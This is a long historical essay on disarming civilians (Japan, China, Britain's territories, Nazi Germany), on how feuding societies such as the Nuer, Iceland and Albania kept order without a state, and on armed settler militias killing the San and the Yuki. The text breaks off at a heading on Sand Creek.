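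*The Purpose and Process of Creating the Sword Hunting Order* (Yabe, 2021) prints the original Japanese text of Hideyoshi's 1588 edict, which has three articles. In the first, Hideyoshi forbade farmers to own swords, short swords, bows, spears, guns or any other weapon. He said that farmers who hoarded weapons withheld their taxes, plotted risings and wronged the men he had granted land to. Their fields would lie idle once he had punished them, so he ordered lords and officials to collect the weapons and send them to him. In the second article, he promised that the swords would become nails and clamps for a giant Buddha in Kyoto, and that this would help the farmers in this life and the next. In the third, he assured farmers that their descendants would prosper if they owned only farm tools. He claimed to act out of "compassionate concern", in the translation reprinted in Samurai Revolution's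 *The Haitōrei Edict*.

Nine days later a monk in Nara recorded in his diary a rumour that the real aim was to stop *ikki*, the leagues in which villagers and minor warriors rebelled. The Buddha was probably a pretext, but Hideyoshi had hardly hidden his purpose, since he mentioned risings in the first article. He had already fought several leagues. In 1585 he destroyed Negoroji, a temple south of Osaka whose monks were expert makers and users of guns. *Instruments of Change* (Conlan, 2010) concludes that powerful weapons could not protect the monks from opposing armies. In 1587 landholders in Higo, on the southern island of Kyushu, rebelled against the lord Hideyoshi had sent to rule them.

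Historians disagree about how widely the edict applied. Fujiki Hisashi thought Hideyoshi issued it to nearly all the territory he controlled, while Yamamoto Hirofumi thought he meant it mainly for Kyushu, to disarm the region after the Higo rising. Yabe also doubts that it was a national law. Only 19 originals and copies survive, and Yabe finds only one recipient among the nearly 30 lords who had sworn obedience to Hideyoshi that April. Fires and wars must have destroyed some copies, but they are unlikely to have destroyed those of almost every great lord. In 1590 Hideyoshi announced that he had taken all the farmers' weapons in Japan's sixty-odd provinces and would now do the same in the far north, but a standard reference work that Yabe cites lists sword hunts in only 11 provinces.

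Officials could be thorough where they did collect weapons. According to Samurai Archives' *Sword Hunt*, they took 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords, 700 daggers and 160 spears from about 3,400 households in one county of Kaga province, or nearly one blade per household.

In 1591 Hideyoshi also tried to stop people from changing occupations. *Exploring Japanese History* explains that he forbade low-ranking samurai to become farmers or townsmen, and farmers to take up trade or crafts. The next year he ordered a national count of people and households by class. Hideyoshi came from a humble village family, and these restrictions would keep others from rising as he had.

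Enomoto's *Giving Up the Gun?* (2018) draws on Japanese historians to argue that the sword hunt, too, was mostly about status. The edict's second article mentions only swords and short swords, and officials let farmers keep guns to shoot boar, deer and other pests. Farmers also needed weapons less because Hideyoshi banned fighting between villages and had officials judge their disputes. In 1610 the government that succeeded his threatened to kill everyone in any village that used weapons to fight over land or water. Fifty years earlier, no central government could have carried out that threat. Hideyoshi won control with armies and kept it with land surveys and courts. The sword hunt depended on that control, though it may have made new risings harder to start.

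### The guns that stayed in the villages

In 1979 Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, published *Giving Up the Gun*, and most English-language writers on Japanese gun control have relied on it since. According to Kirkus Reviews (1979), the book claims that the Japanese gave up guns for more than 200 years after 1637. Perrin took this as proof that people can control technology. *A Giant Step Back* (1979), a review in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, accepted his account of events but doubted that lesson, because Japan at the time was a closed, feudal country at peace.

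Japanese farmers kept guns and swords, contrary to the story that they were disarmed. Enomoto reports that farmers in the main parts of the Kumamoto domain, a territory under one lord, owned 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, farmers had more than 1,000 guns and the samurai had 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and the number of guns rose to 586 by 1836. In 1633 the lord of Kumamoto also ordered ordinary farmers to carry short swords and fined those who did not.

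Perrin's date of 1637 comes from the rising in Shimabara and Amakusa, in which an estimated 14,000 farmers, many of them Christians, rebelled against their lords. *Early Modern Japanese Firepower and the Siege of Hara Castle* (Keith, 2008) finds that handguns mattered more than cannon in the final siege, particularly for the rebels. The government needed about 120,000 men to defeat the rebels, and killed most of the estimated 37,000 rebels and family members. One of the two lords then confiscated 324 guns and 1,450 swords and short swords from the surviving rebels in his territory. But the government dismissed him for failing to prevent the rising, and in 1639 his replacement gave the weapons back.

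The Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers of Japan from 1603 to 1868, mainly used registration and licensing. From 1657, according to Samurai Archives, they licensed village guns for hunting, for scaring animals or, very rarely, for defence against people. Identical guns could be licensed for different uses. Guns nominally belonged to the domain, which kept the register, but villagers supervised them from day to day. Enomoto describes a village that refused to let a man keep his gun for another year because people thought him selfish, and gave it to someone they trusted more. The shoguns also restricted gun-making, as Perrin says, but gunsmiths continued to supply the shogunate, according to MLIT's *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a Japanese government text.

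The registers were never complete. In the late 1830s inspectors found unregistered guns in 498 villages around Edo, the shogun's capital (now Tokyo). According to Samurai Archives, most owners kept these guns in plain sight and had simply failed to follow complicated rules. The shogunate was worried about outlaws and masterless samurai, and it confiscated many of the guns.

These well-armed villagers protested often but rarely used their weapons. White's *Ikki* covers nearly three centuries of popular protest under Tokugawa rule. The historian Suda Tsutomu studied 1,430 peasant protests and found people carrying or using weapons in only 15, almost all in the nineteenth century. Enomoto attributes this restraint to an informal bargain in which farmers brought guns to protests only to fire signals and lords did not shoot at farmers, partly because a lord who did would lose his legitimacy.

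Figures for ordinary violence are much poorer. A magistrate's record from late seventeenth-century Edo lists 300 deaths and injuries, about 250 of them apparently from blades. The clerk noted the type of blade in about 100 cases, and 70 of those involved short swords, which townsmen could legally carry. The record can't be used to calculate a murder rate, but it shows that a ban on carrying long swords left people with other deadly weapons.

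Tokugawa farmers are therefore a difficult example for both sides of the modern argument about guns. They had many guns but seldom shot anyone. They sometimes won lower taxes by protesting, but they never gained any say in choosing their rulers, even where they had five times as many guns as the samurai.

### Conscripts and samurai

The men who overthrew Japan's shogunate in 1868 were mostly samurai, and within ten years the government they founded had abolished the privileges of their class. Its 1872 gun regulations required civilians to license and register military-style weapons but not hunting guns. In January 1873 it introduced conscription. Men aged 20 had to serve for three years, but the government exempted heads of households, their heirs and anyone who could pay 270 yen.

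An official notice had described military service as a "blood tax", and some villagers took the phrase literally. In 1873, crowds in Mimasaka, in western Japan, attacked officials and schools and killed 18 people from outcaste communities, which the government had recently granted equal status. Howell (2006) argues that historians need to view such outbreaks in the context of the everyday conflict that was already common by the middle of the century.

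In March 1876 Japan's government banned the wearing of swords, except by soldiers and police on duty and at certain ceremonies. Samurai could still own swords, and Enomoto points out that they could carry them in a bag. The ban mainly took away the visible mark of their rank. That August the government also replaced their yearly stipends with bonds, which left many much poorer.

The most serious revolt began in Satsuma, in southern Kyushu. Saigō Takamori, a hero of the 1868 Meiji Restoration, had resigned from the government and gone home, where his followers ran military schools. In January 1877 the government tried to remove the ammunition from Satsuma's arsenals, but Saigō's students seized it first. Saigō marched north with about 13,000 men, and perhaps 30,000 fought for him in all. Fewer than 4,000 soldiers, many of them conscripts, held Kumamoto Castle against him for about 50 days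 until help arrived.

Most of Saigō's men set out with rifles and came to rely on swords as their ammunition ran out. Samurai Revolution describes rebels who refused to use guns because they preferred to die with traditional weapons, and there may have been some. The government had steamships, telegraph lines, factories and about 60,000 men, including former samurai whom it sent into battle as police swordsmen. About 13,000 men died, roughly half on each side, before Saigō's last stand that September.

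The government defeated the samurai because it could replace soldiers and cartridges and they could not. The sword ban did not defeat them, and it may have helped to provoke them. No large samurai revolt followed, although former samurai used swords to kill Ōkubo Toshimichi, the government's most powerful minister, in May 1878. Conscripts had to wait a long time for any political reward. Only about 1 percent of the population could vote in the first national election in 1890, and parliament did not extend the vote to all men until 1925.

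Japan's present strict gun laws began under American occupation. The country was not thoroughly searched for weapons until after it surrendered in 1945, when the occupying forces ordered the police to disarm civilians as well as the military. Enomoto reports that by the end of March 1946 the police had collected 897,786 Japanese swords, 384,212 hunting rifles and many military weapons.

### China, Scotland, Ireland and India

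In 221 BC the king of Qin conquered the last of his rivals and became the first emperor of China. The historian Sima Qian, writing more than a century later, recorded that the emperor gathered the empire's weapons at his capital and melted them into bells and twelve giant statues. The emperor died in 210. The next year rain delayed 900 conscripts on their way to a frontier post, and because the penalty for lateness was death, they killed their officers and rebelled. The essayist Jia Yi described their followers as fighting with hoes and sticks. Even after collecting the weapons, the dynasty depended on the obedience of its officials and soldiers. Many of them soon changed sides, and within three years rebels had destroyed the dynasty.

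The Scottish Highlands come closest to an experiment, because the British Parliament tried to disarm them both before and after it had firm control. After many clans rose for the exiled Stuart kings in 1715, Parliament passed a Disarming Act that offered payment for weapons. Clans loyal to the government tended to hand in good weapons, while its enemies handed in scrap. A stricter act of 1725 allowed searches. General George Wade had estimated that the Highlands contained 22,000 men able to bear arms. He collected 2,685 weapons that year and licensed drovers, merchants and others to carry arms. In 1745 Charles Edward Stuart was still able to raise an army there, which took Edinburgh and marched as far south as Derby.

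The British army destroyed the Jacobite army at Culloden in April 1746. Parliament then passed a harsher disarming act, which also banned Highland dress for civilian men. The clans never rose again, but the act was only a small part of the reason. Troops also burned farms and drove off cattle, and Parliament abolished the chiefs' hereditary courts and the form of landholding under which tenants owed military service. Highlanders could still carry weapons and wear tartan in the British army, and thousands joined it.

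In Ireland, too, disarmament followed a defeat. The last Catholic army surrendered to William III in 1691, and many of its soldiers left for France. An act of 1695 ordered Irish Catholics to give up their arms, six years after the English Bill of Rights had allowed Protestants to have them. Catholic gentlemen covered by the surrender terms could keep a sword, a pair of pistols and a gun. Ireland then had no major Catholic rising for a century, though secret societies attacked tithe collectors and landlords' property from the 1760s.

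Irish Protestants, meanwhile, used their weapons to bargain. While Britain's army was busy in America, tens of thousands of them formed Volunteer companies, paraded with cannon and demanded reform. Britain lifted most restrictions on Irish trade by 1780 and gave the Irish Parliament more independence in 1782. This is good evidence that rulers make concessions to armed people they can't easily crush. Catholics, however, were most of the population and still could not vote for that parliament or sit in it. They regained the vote in 1793, and those with enough property could own guns again. In 1798 Catholic and Protestant rebels fought largely with pikes, which any blacksmith could make. Estimates of the dead range from 10,000 to 30,000.

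The British relied more on licences in India. The Indian Arms Act of 1878 required a licence to own or carry a gun, but its rules exempted Europeans and people of mixed descent. They also exempted some Indian nobles and the whole Coorg community, whom the British regarded as loyal. Officials in the American South could use licensing laws against Black residents in much the same way without mentioning race.

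The Arms Act came 21 years after the rebellion of 1857, so it can't explain how the British regained control. Indian soldiers in British service began that rebellion, and a law on private weapons would not have disarmed them. After the rebellion, the British kept roughly one European soldier for every two Indian ones and gave most of the artillery to European troops. These changes probably did more than gun licensing to prevent another revolt. Licensing also did not prevent mass violence during the partition of 1947, when people killed at least several hundred thousand of their neighbours, often with knives, swords and farm tools.

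### The dispute over Nazi gun law

Stephen Halbrook, an American lawyer who supports gun rights, argues that gun control helped the Nazis persecute Jews. The democratic Weimar Republic passed a gun licensing law in 1928, and a 1931 decree let local authorities register and confiscate guns. When the Nazis took power in 1933, the police could use the resulting records to search the homes of Jews and political opponents. In the weeks before the pogrom of 9–10 November 1938, Berlin's police took 1,702 guns from the city's Jews. On 11 November the interior minister banned Jews throughout Germany from owning guns, ammunition or blades meant as weapons.

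Bernard Harcourt, a law professor, replied in 2004 that the Nazis had loosened the gun laws for most Germans. Their Weapons Act of March 1938 ended the permit requirement for buying rifles and shotguns but kept it for handguns. It lowered the minimum age from 20 to 18, made carry permits valid for three years instead of one, and exempted many party officials. But it also barred Jews from the gun trade and let officials refuse permits to people they considered unreliable. Harcourt concludes that the Nazis favoured guns for Germans they trusted and disarmed Jews as part of the wider campaign against them.

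Harcourt and Halbrook agree on most of the facts. Harcourt describes the law better, since a government that wanted to disarm Germans as a whole would not have stopped requiring licenses for rifles. Halbrook is right that registration records can remain after the government that introduced them is gone. The Weimar officials who drew up the lists meant to curb street fighting between political parties, but they had no control over who would read them after 1933.

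Halbrook's case is weaker when he suggests that armed Jews could have changed what followed. By November 1938 the Nazis controlled the police, the courts and the army, and Jews made up less than 1 percent of the population. A family with a pistol might have driven off a few attackers or delayed an arrest, which could have mattered a great deal to that family. But the government could also use armed resistance to justify more violence. On 7 November a 17-year-old Jewish refugee in Paris shot a German diplomat, and the Nazis used the diplomat's death as their excuse for the pogrom.

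## How did armed families keep order where there was no state?

Rulers usually had to defeat a population before they could disarm it. In some places no ruler managed this for centuries, and families kept their weapons and dealt with killers themselves. Many did so through *feud*, a cycle of retaliation between groups of kin that follows shared rules and can end in a payment. Weber defined the state by its claim to a monopoly of legitimate violence. In a feuding society, any family may use violence, within customary limits on when and against whom.

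### How a feud works

The best-known account of feuding is *The Nuer* (Evans-Pritchard, 1940), which describes cattle herders in what is now South Sudan who had no courts or rulers. A man who felt wronged challenged the offender to a duel, and nearly all older men had scars from a club or spear. Yet Evans-Pritchard thought the fear of starting a feud was the main protection for anyone's life and property.

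When one Nuer man killed another, the dead man's close paternal relatives had a duty to avenge him. They could kill the killer or any of his close paternal relatives. This put even peaceable cousins at risk, but avengers only had to know which family was responsible. The rule also gave every family a reason to restrain its hotheads.

Custom also limited the weapons. Men of the same village fought with clubs, because a death could split the village. Even close relatives could not join in. Men of different villages fought with spears, and every adult man took part. People knew how deadly such a fight would be, so they were often willing to let elders intervene.

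After a killing, the killer hurried to the home of a leopard-skin chief, a ritual expert who could not give orders but whose homestead was a place where bloodshed was forbidden. The avengers watched for a chance to spear the killer outside. Some weeks later, when tempers had cooled, the chief offered them cattle from the killer's family. Honour required them to refuse. The chief then argued and threatened to curse them until they gave way, and they could say they had accepted only out of respect for him.

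Among the Nuer, a killer's family in theory owed the dead man's family 40 to 50 cattle. Once they had handed over about 20, they could move about fairly safely, though the rest of the debt might remain unpaid for years. Nuer told Evans-Pritchard that "a feud never ends". The dead man's family used some of the cattle to marry a wife in his name, and prayed that she would have a son to avenge him.

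These customs worked best between neighbours, who had to go on living together, while unsettled deaths accumulated between distant sections of a tribe. Strength mattered as much as justice. Nuer could list the compensation for injuries, such as ten cattle for a broken leg, but Evans-Pritchard recorded nobody receiving it except through a government court. He did his fieldwork soon after British forces had subdued the Nuer, so he knew much of the older system only from what people told him.

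### Why enemies had reasons to settle

In *The Peace in the Feud* (1955), the anthropologist Max Gluckman used Evans-Pritchard's research to explain why feuds did not break up such societies. He argued that the customs that divide people also reunite them. Nuer men had to marry outside their own clan, so a man called on to fight another family might find his wife's brothers on the other side. He also lived among people who were not his relatives and needed their help with the herds. People with ties to both sides press for a settlement.

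Cattle debts created some of these ties. In *Kinship and Credit among the Nuer*, Okamura and Glickman debate Glickman's claim that unpaid bridewealth, the cattle a groom's family owes the bride's, did more than shared descent to hold Nuer society together. Most husbands paid in instalments, so a man had claims on cattle in many other herds, which protected him if disease or raiders took his own. Glickman also saw these debts as central to feuds, so it is uncertain how much they helped keep the peace.

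Ernest Gellner gave more weight to the balance of numbers. In *Saints of the Atlas* (1969) he described Berber tribes in the mountains of Morocco, which were divided into clans of similar strength, and the clans into smaller groups. Rival clans would unite against another tribe. No group could easily dominate the rest, and the tribes took care that no chief could either. The clans took turns supplying a chief for a year, and only men from the other clans could vote. Families of hereditary saints, who did not fight, mediated disputes. A man accused of a serious crime had to bring relatives to swear to his innocence, as many as 40 for a killing. Relatives who thought he was guilty could refuse, which gave them a peaceful way to abandon a troublemaker.

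Real clans were less balanced than this. Henry Munson argued in 1993 that the Ait Atta, a large Moroccan tribe, often did not take sides the way Gellner's model predicts. Evans-Pritchard also noticed that some Nuer lineages grew while others shrank and attached themselves to stronger ones.

Christopher Boehm's *Blood Revenge* (1984) reconstructs feuding in Montenegro, where mountain tribes governed themselves until the nineteenth century, often while fighting the Ottomans. Boehm thinks the tribesmen deliberately used feud to prevent unlimited fighting within a tribe, which would have made it easy to conquer. A clan could expel or even kill a member who kept provoking other clans. To end a feud, the two sides typically chose 24 arbitrators, who counted the dead and wounded on each side and put a price on the difference. The killer then crawled to the victim's relatives with his weapon hanging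 from his neck, and the families became godparents to each other's children. Montenegro's rulers suppressed feuding in the mid-nineteenth century, partly by executing people who took revenge.

### When does the threat of revenge prevent killing?

In a hypothetical example, a family can gain grazing land worth 12 cattle by killing the man who uses it. If his relatives retaliate or force the killer's family to pay, it loses the equivalent of 40 cattle. Killing him is a bad bargain if

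p × 40 > 12

where p is the chance that his relatives succeed. The threat therefore works if p is above 30 percent. A large family that succeeds 60 percent of the time imposes an expected cost of 24 cattle and is fairly safe. A small family that succeeds 20 percent of the time imposes a cost of only 8, so others can profit by killing its men. The small family may have just as many spears per man. It needs more relatives, or a powerful friend.

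Suppose instead that the victim's family always retaliates but blames the wrong people one time in five. The killer's expected loss falls only from 40 to 32, so the threat still deters him. But when the family blames the wrong people, it kills an innocent man, and the same rules require his family to avenge him. The first family thinks its own killing was justified, so it treats that revenge as a new murder and strikes back, and the killing continues even though both families are following the rules.

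If each killing leads to another with probability q, the average number of deaths, including the first, is 1/(1 − q). If mediators settle half of all cases, q is 0.5 and the average is two deaths. If they settle only one case in ten, the average is ten. When revenge is more certain, it prevents more planned murders, but a mistake or an accident also leads to many more deaths.

Feuding societies had customs that reduced this danger. A Nuer killer could not eat or drink until a leopard-skin chief had cut his arm to let out the dead man's blood, so he had good reason to identify himself at once. Icelandic law required a killer to announce the killing soon afterwards, and treated a concealed killing as a much more shameful crime.

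### Honour

A man without police to protect him also gains from seeming quick to take offence, because that deters robbers. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen used this idea to explain why white men in the American South killed each other in arguments more often than those in the North. Many early southern settlers came from herding families in Scotland and Ulster. Thieves can drive off a herd overnight, so herders particularly need a reputation for revenge. Nisbett and Cohen proposed that the resulting culture of honour persisted after it had stopped being useful.

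With two colleagues, they tested part of this theory in 1996 on white male students at the University of Michigan. As each student in the test group walked down a corridor, a man bumped him with his shoulder and called him an "asshole". In the first experiment, with 83 students, observers rated 85 percent of the insulted southerners as at least as angry as they were amused, compared with 35 percent of the insulted northerners. The students then completed a story in which a man makes a pass at another man's fiancée. Among southerners, 75 percent of those insulted wrote a violent or threatening ending, compared with 25 percent of the others. The insult did not make northerners' endings more violent.

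The second experiment, with 173 students, measured stress hormones in saliva. Cortisol rose by 79 percent in insulted southerners and by 33 to 42 percent in the other groups. In a third experiment, a large man walked towards each student down a corridor too narrow for both. Southerners who had not been insulted were the politest and stepped aside when he was about 2.7 metres away. Insulted southerners did not step aside until he was less than a metre away. Northerners stepped aside at about 1.9 metres, insulted or not.

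The differences are large, but the samples were small, and southerners who choose a northern university may not be typical. Several other measures in the experiments showed no effect. The link to herding is less certain than the reactions in the corridor. In 2000, Rebekah Chu, Craig Rivera and Colin Loftin re-examined the homicide figures for southern counties and found no support for the link. But in 2014, Pauline Grosjean found that southern counties with more Scottish and Ulster settlers in 1790 have higher murder rates today, mainly where early courts and government were weak. Her result suggests that herders' habits of revenge persisted where people still needed them.

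### Iceland's commonwealth

Norse settlers began to arrive in Iceland around 870 and founded a national assembly, the Althing, in about 930. Each independent farmer declared himself the follower of one of several dozen chieftains. *From Charismatic Power to State Power* (Jakobsson, 2016) explains that farmers could change their allegiance, so a chieftain had to be energetic and persuasive to keep them. A chieftaincy was private property, which its owner could sell, give away or leave to an heir.

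In medieval Iceland, chieftains appointed farmers as judges. A court could fine an offender, exile him for three years or outlaw him for life, and anyone could kill a full outlaw. Icelandic law let victims who were too weak to enforce a verdict transfer their claim to somebody stronger, as the economist David Friedman pointed out in 1979. Suppose a victim has a 10 percent chance of collecting compensation worth 30 cows, while a chieftain has an 80 percent chance. The claim is worth 3 cows to the victim and 24 to the chieftain, so both gain if he buys it for any price in between. The offender now faces an 80 percent chance of having to pay, which also protects other weak people by deterring offences against them.

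Historians tend to be less impressed by this market. Jesse Byock describes chieftains who took farmers' land in return for their help. William Miller, in *Bloodtaking and Peacemaking* (1990), treats lawsuits as one more way to pursue a feud, alongside violence and arbitration. Sigurðsson writes in *The Role of Arbitration in the Settlement of Disputes in Iceland* that a chieftain had to support a follower even if the follower had a weak case, or his other followers would doubt him. This resembles the maintenance that Parliament complained about in England, except that an Icelander could more easily find another lord.

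Most settlements were compromises. Byock and Miller emphasise the goodwill of mediators, but Sigurðsson thinks many intervened because they were friends or relatives of both sides and could not fight for either, much as Gluckman would expect. Chieftains helped to decide about three-quarters of the arbitrations Sigurðsson studied. In one case from around 1180, the wife of a chieftain named Páll tried to gouge out the eye of another chieftain, Sturla, and wounded his face. Sturla demanded compensation worth 240 cows. Jón Loptsson, the most powerful chieftain in Iceland, made him reduce his claim, but also gave him presents and offered to bring up Sturla's son Snorri. Sturla accepted the equivalent of 30 cows.

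Arbitration could also fail for years. Sturla's feud with a chieftain named Einarr began around 1157, when Sturla helped hide who had fathered the child of Einarr's sister. The feud continued through an ordeal by hot iron, two sentences of exile, the burning of Sturla's farm and a battle. It ended in 1172, when the two most powerful chieftains in the country gave a verdict that Sturla and Einarr both accepted.

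*Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order* (Gogłoza, 2018) shows that few people in medieval Iceland could choose their own protectors, although libertarians admire it as a society of free farmers who did. In the early twelfth century Iceland had about 60,000 people, of whom 4,560 were farmers with full rights. Servants and other dependants followed whichever chieftain their householder chose. People could drive away, castrate or even kill an able-bodied man without a fixed home and face no penalty. Historians disagree about tenants. Orri Vésteinsson thinks they depended too much on their landlords to choose freely, while Sigurðsson thinks they were fewer and fairly independent.

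### How a few families took over

*Viking Age Iceland* (2022) dates the first chieftains who controlled whole regions to the late twelfth century. In 1190, Guðmundr Þorvaldsson acquired two chieftaincies in the north and abolished the local spring assembly, claiming that this would prevent conflict. Farmers there could no longer play one chieftain against another. Sturla's sons inherited a modest position in 1183 and built a regional lordship in less than ten years. By the 1220s, about half a dozen families held nearly all the chieftaincies.

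Their struggles gave the Sturlung age, roughly 1220 to 1264, its name. Earlier chieftains had usually fought with small groups of followers, but more than 2,000 men met at Örlygsstaðir in 1238, and about 100 died at Haugsnes in 1246. The Norwegian king Hákon IV recruited several rival chieftains as his retainers. Snorri, by then a famous historian and poet, had promised to bring Iceland under the Norwegian king but did nothing about it, and a rival had him killed in 1241 with the king's approval. Between 1262 and 1264 the Icelanders agreed to accept Hákon as king and pay him tax, and he promised them peace and six trading ships a year.

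The commonwealth had lasted about 330 years, although real competition between chieftains had ended in parts of the country after about 250 years. The economist Birgir Runólfsson blames the tithe, a church tax introduced in 1096 or 1097. Chieftains who owned churches kept part of it, which gave them an income that did not depend on pleasing their followers. Jakobsson also attributes much of the change to the church, but through ideas of territorial authority as well as money. In 1190 the archbishop banned priests from holding chieftaincies, which removed some of the Sturlungs' rivals.

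Other explanations give the church less importance. In *Friendship between Chieftains*, Sigurðsson (2017) sees power gathering in fewer hands from the first settlement, which would mean the system was never stable. Icelandic nationalists traditionally blamed treacherous chieftains and the Norwegian king. Iceland Review (2016) reports that some historians now consider the term "civil wars" an exaggeration and see the same concentration of power that was happening elsewhere in Europe.

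The king is the least convincing first cause, because the regional lords were in place before he began to recruit them. The tithe came about 80 years before those lords, but the gap matters little if their families needed generations to accumulate land. Chieftaincies that people could buy and inherit would probably have become concentrated even without the tithe. No authority could stop a rich family from acquiring another chieftaincy, and every family that lost its own made the next takeover easier. This is close to Elias's monopoly mechanism, except that a foreign king ended up in control instead of one of the competing families.

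Norwegian rule ended the fighting between chieftains, but farmers lost the chieftains' patronage. Sigurðsson (2009) explains in *Changing Layers of Jurisdiction and the Reshaping of Icelandic Society c. 1220-1350* that chieftains who needed followers had given farmers feasts and gifts and partly subsidised their farms. After 1264 the leading men no longer needed the farmers' support, and they bought farms from their former friends. More farmers became tenants, and around 1300 farmers wrote to the king complaining of poverty.

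### What feuding cost

Friedman estimated that even during the Sturlung age, Icelanders killed each other at about the American murder rate of the 1970s, nearly 10 per 100,000 people a year. He relied on deaths in the sagas, which focus on chieftains and battles and probably leave out many ordinary killings, so the true rate was probably higher, but nobody knows by how much.

Records from medieval towns and counties give higher figures. In *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime*, Eisner reports Ted Gurr's estimates for England of about 20 homicides per 100,000 people in the Middle Ages, 10 around 1600 and 1 in the twentieth century. Eisner's own estimate for fourteenth-century London and York is 20 to 25, according to Independent on Saturday's *Medieval England’s murder hot spots revealed in new ‘killer map’* (2025). He puts Oxford, where students were often the killers, at about 100.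 London's rate in 2023 was about 1.2. Italy's rate fell even more steeply, from more than 70 in the fifteenth century to about 1 now, according to estimates summarised in The Independent's *Living in some US cities is like living in the Middle Ages*.

These figures depend on old records and guesses about population. If Oxford had about 7,000 people, its homicide rate is based on about seven killings a year. *Hard numbers*, which reviews objections to the long-term trend, points out that historians assume officials recorded killings fairly consistently. Many medieval victims would also have survived with modern medicine.

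Fourteenth-century England had kings, coroners and royal courts, so its murder rate cannot show how deadly life is without a state. But most killers in London, York and Oxford escaped punishment, and a government that claims the right to punish killers protects people much better once it can catch them.

The mountain tribes of northern Albania are a closer comparison. They lived under the *Kanun*, customary law that allowed revenge but protected women and guests, and forbade avengers to kill a man in his own home. Around 1900, according to figures collected by the Hungarian scholar Franz Nopcsa, killings caused about 42 percent of male deaths in Toplana, the worst-affected tribe. In most tribes the share was much smaller.

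Albania's communist government suppressed feuding after 1944 with executions, prison and a secret police force. When communism collapsed in 1991, some families revived quarrels almost 50 years old, and others began new ones over land the state had returned to private owners. In 1997 fraudulent investment schemes ruined many Albanians, the government lost control of much of the country, and crowds looted more than half a million weapons from army depots. The weapons helped people settle scores without the elders and mediators who had once restrained feuds.

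Estimates of deaths from Albanian feuds vary enormously. The Committee of Nationwide Reconciliation, an organisation that mediates feuds, claimed in 2008 that they had killed 9,500 people since 1991. That is probably more than all the murders recorded in Albania in those years. Government figures show 45 feud killings in 1998 and only one in 2009, but officials had reasons to play down the problem, and police may have listed some revenge killings as ordinary murders. Feuds also kept men and boys indoors, sometimes for years, because the Kanun protected them only at home.

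## What did armed settlers do to the people around them?

Fear of revenge restrained Nuer and Albanian families because their neighbours could fight back. On many colonial frontiers, settlers shared weapons and authority widely among themselves, while the people whose land they wanted had few guns or none. Frontier history is therefore a good test of the fifth premise of the armed-citizen argument, that armed people do not use their weapons to dominate unarmed people.

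### The Cape commandos

*A total extinction confidently hoped for* (Adhikari, 2010) describes how Dutch-speaking livestock farmers, or Boers, attacked the San, the hunter-gatherers of southern Africa. The Dutch East India Company ran the Cape Colony as a supply station for its ships and did not want to pay for a frontier army, so it relied on *commandos*, mounted militias of farmers and their servants. The men were 16 to 60 years old, elected their own officers and drilled every year. They served without pay and brought their own guns, horses and food, while the Company supplied gunpowder and shot. A local farmer with an official post could call out a commando and report it afterwards. In its formal rules, the commando was close to the militia that republican writers admired.

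The farmers occupied the springs, and their herds ate the grazing that wild game needed. The San raided the herds, partly from hunger and partly to drive the farmers away. Commandos then looked for San campfires, surrounded the sleepers at night and attacked at dawn. They killed nearly all the men and took many of the women and children as forced labourers. In 1774 a commando of 250 men killed 503 San and captured 239, and only one settler died. Adhikari conservatively estimates that commandos killed 300 to 400 San a year from about 1770 to 1798, or roughly 8,400 to 11,200 in total. When the Dutch arrived in 1652, about 30,000 San lived in the area that became the colony.

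Governors at first told commandos to spare peaceful San, but the commandos often disobeyed. In June 1777 the colony's ruling council approved killing San wherever commandos found them. Adhikari thinks the decision changed little on the frontier, where farmers were already doing this. The Company could have pressured the farmers, who depended on Cape Town for ammunition, but the commandos saved it the cost of an army, and it collected rent on the land they took.

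Farmers in the Swellendam district rebelled against the Company in 1795. One of their demands was the right to keep captured San and their descendants as slaves.

### California's volunteer militias

The Yuki lived in and around Round Valley, about 150 miles north of San Francisco. According to *California's Yuki Indians* (Madley 2008), white ranchers settled there in 1856, and ranching destroyed much of the Yuki's food. Some Yuki killed cattle to eat. One settler testified that whites killed ten or fifteen Indians for every animal.

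In July 1859 Walter Jarboe recruited 17 men as the Eel River Rangers. He promised that they would be paid by the state or, if it refused, by Serranus Hastings, a rich landowner and former chief justice of California. An army major, Edward Johnson, had already told Governor John Weller that the Indians were the ones who needed protection, but Weller still made Jarboe a militia officer in September. By the time Weller disbanded the Rangers in January 1860, Jarboe claimed to have killed 283 "warriors" and taken 292 prisoners. Johnson and a federal agent reported that the Rangers were also killing women and children. The Yuki Indians had killed perhaps nine whites in all. The legislature paid $9,347 towards Jarboe's bill, and in 1861 Congress gave California $400,000 for militia campaigns, including those of 1859.

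State law made the Yuki easier to attack. An 1854 act banned the sale of guns and ammunition to Indians, and courts could not convict a white man on an Indian's testimony. Early in 1859 an army lieutenant, Edward Dillon, arrested a settler for beating an Indian with a club. Twenty-five settlers surrounded Dillon's house and threatened violence, and the prisoner escaped. Dillon's superiors then told him to avoid arresting whites. The settlers had stood up to soldiers, as believers in an armed citizenry hope neighbours will, but they did so to protect a man who had beaten someone weaker.

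Between 6,000 and 20,000 Yuki lived in the area in 1854. Ten years later officials counted 300. Madley found no evidence of a deadly epidemic among the Yuki in those years, though disease killed many other California Indians. He blames the decline on killing, kidnapping, hunger, and venereal disease spread through rape.

California's first governor, Peter Burnett, told legislators in 1851 to expect a "war of extermination". The state then authorised $1.29 million for militia campaigns, according to the Office of the Governor's *Governor Newsom Issues Apology to Native Americans for State's Historical Wrongdoings* (2019). Madley puts the figure at up to $1.51 million in an interview with Karlin, *The Hidden History of How California Was Built on Genocide*. He counts 24 state militia expeditions between 1850 and 1861, which killed at least 1,342 people. The US Army killed between 1,688 and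 3,741 from 1846 to 1873. Vigilantes killed at least 6,460, about two-thirds of Madley's minimum total of 9,492, according to a passage of his that Blakemore quotes. Madley argues that the militia campaigns encouraged vigilantes by showing that the state would reward killers instead of punishing them.

Some historians dispute these totals or the word "genocide". Gary Clayton Anderson estimates only about 2,000 murders and thinks disease had killed most California Indians by 1851. He prefers the term "ethnic cleansing". *Denial of Genocide in the California Gold Rush Era* (Ostler 2021) shows that Anderson reached his low population figure for 1851 partly by treating counts of a few villages as counts of whole regions. The historian Alan Taylor also objects to "genocide", because governments of the time were too weak and divided to organise killing as the Nazis did. California's government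 was weak and divided, but it could still do a great deal of harm by paying volunteers.

### Sand Creek

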